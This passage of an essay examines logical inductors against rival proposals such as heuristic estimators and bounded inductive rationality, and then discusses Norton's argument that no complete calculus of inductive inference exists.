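Each of the main virtues of logical inductors has a counterpart elsewhere in the table, but no rival listed combines a computable procedure, coherent limits and timely beliefs about all the sentences of arithmetic. The combination is therefore much better evidence for the criterion than any of these virtues alone. However, the 2015 algorithm works within a time limit and the proposal by Hutter and others satisfies Gaifman inductivity, and logical inductors do neither. Someone who cares most about deadlines or about generalizing from instances has no reason to treat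 logical inductors as the standard for the other proposals.

Heuristic estimators, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, are harder to place in the table because the proposal began with a list of properties and no estimator that satisfied them all. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and some arguments about it, and produces an estimate that further arguments can change. By default, it treats two facts as independent. Near a million, about 7.2 percent of numbers are prime, so independence suggests that about 0.5 percent of numbers $n$ have both $n$ and $n+2$ prime. An argument about divisibility by 2, 3 and other small primes then raises the estimate by about a third. This kind of estimate is available on the first day, which the logical induction criterion does not guarantee. Because the list of properties came first, the researchers could not have chosen the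 properties to fit a finished definition.

### From prices to choices

Carnap's test of fruitfulness is about what people can do with a concept. Garrabrant and colleagues expected that logical inductors could already replace the logically omniscient reasoners in game theory and economics. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) considered the obvious way to do this, maximizing expected payoff using a logical inductor's probabilities. They rejected it because it can lead an agent to take five dollars instead of ten. Random exploration would help, but they did not want rationality to require it, so they wrote a new criterion.

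Their agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never says what the other options would have paid. Efficient programs called *hypotheses* compete to advise the agent, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion has two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate and $r_t$ its reward on round $t$, then

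$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

The second part concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this infinitely often, the agent may keep rejecting it only if tests have discredited it. A test is a round on which the agent takes the recommended option. With $h_t$ for the promised reward and $M$ for the set of test rounds, the hypothesis has the record

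$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this record has to fall towards minus infinity over the rounds on which the agent rejects it.

The two parts together solve the problem of the two bills. Count the ten-dollar bill as a reward of 1 and the five as 0.5, and consider the hypothesis that always recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent receives 1 whenever it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate its own reward at 1. Since it may not overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also approach 1. The share of days on which it takes the five therefore approaches zero, whereas an agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing money.

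The criterion also works where an omniscient agent would contradict itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No agent could always know both values and choose the better option, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more. Under the new criterion, a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and estimates its payoff at 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent learns to take that option nearly always.

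Several things had to change in the move from beliefs to choices.

| | Logical induction criterion | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A price for every sentence | One choice and one estimate per round |
| Tested against | Efficient traders | Efficiently computable hypotheses |
| Feedback | Proofs | Rewards of the chosen options |
| How a reasoner fails | A trader has limited losses and unlimited gains | The agent keeps overestimating, or keeps rejecting hypotheses whose records do not justify it |
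| How the algorithm works | Finds prices that the pool of traders can't beat | Auctions each decision to the highest-bidding hypothesis |

In the auction, a hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its wealth. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so it loses wealth when it promises too much. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances, such as $1/(t\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ on round $t$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, which pays for endless retesting, but the total given out per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, far less than the brute-force search for prices takes. It must have some extra time for much the same reason that a logical inductor needs more than its traders.

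Oesterheld and colleagues derive properties like those of logical inductors for agents that satisfy a different criterion. If an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent's average reward will reach that amount, so it avoids Dutch books in the limit. If an option's payoffs look random with some average, the agent will do at least as well as that average. For example, it learns to prefer a sure reward of 0.6 to a bet on a distant binary digit of pi, provided nobody can efficiently predict such digits. Protection from money pumps and good treatment of random-looking sequences therefore do not depend on the exact logical induction criterion, and seem to come from the broader idea of testing a reasoner against every efficient strategy.

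Coherence does not carry over in the same way, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply coherence like that of logical inductors. The new criterion also keeps the old one's weakness at finite times, and they deny that any theory could determine the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture in practice. The criterion does not remove the danger of exploration either, because a hypothesis that keeps promising a reward of 1 for a disastrous action has to fail infinitely many tests, although the tests may become very rare.

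Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents learn to play a game with each other, their play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than that player could guarantee with a fixed choice. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such pattern. So this criterion doesn't single out one way to play, just as the logical induction criterion doesn't single out one price for an undecidable sentence.

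### What later work has used

Bounded inductive rationality is the clearest case of the criterion leading to new theory, but it borrows more from the method than from the definition. Other later results, such as those on averages and on skipped days, are about logical inductors themselves. Carnap held that a fruitful logical concept should yield theorems, and these results are theorems, but they don't show that the concept helps with anything else.

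The criterion has been less useful as a model of reasoners with limited computing power. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper bound on what such a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. It proposes adding both, because a theory that could predict the results of machine learning experiments would make some of them unnecessary. *Math for AI safety* introduces logical induction, which suggests that people still find the definition worth knowing ten years on, but this is not evidence that they have applied it.

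### Norton's objection to any complete calculus

The freedom to choose a limiting price may be unavoidable. In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues that no formal calculus can settle all questions about how strongly one proposition supports another. He considers calculi in which deductive relations among the propositions fix the strengths of support, and in which these strengths stabilize as we divide the possibilities more and more finely. He shows that, given a further continuity condition, any such calculus is trivial, because all its strengths of support converge to a single value.

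Suppose we know only that someone is in Boston, New York or Chicago. The three possibilities have the same deductive relations, so a rule based only on those relations must treat them alike and might give each a probability of one third. If we divide Boston into 1,000 locations, there are 1,002 possibilities, and the same rule gives Boston a probability of 99.8 percent. If we then divide New York into a million locations, Boston falls to about 0.1 percent. We know that dividing a city more finely shouldn't change the probability that someone is there, but we can't learn this from the deductive relations.

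The theorem does not apply to logical inductors because they do not meet its first condition. Two logical inductors can receive the same proofs and still end at 1 percent and 99 percent for the same undecidable sentence. The difference comes from the list of traders and their starting weights, which the deductive relations do not fix. Once those are set, the market's price for "the person is in Boston" can settle even as the market prices ever finer claims about streets and rooms.

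But anyone who answers this way accepts much of what Norton says, since the strength of support now depends on something the criterion leaves open. Whether Garrabrant and colleagues can accept that depends on what they mean by "a portion". If they mean that inexploitability is one of several requirements on good reasoning, they can agree with Norton that the rest has to come from elsewhere. If they mean the criterion to describe long-run belief completely, they have to either accept that 1 percent and 99 percent are equally good final opinions about the consistency of PA or explain what makes one of them better.
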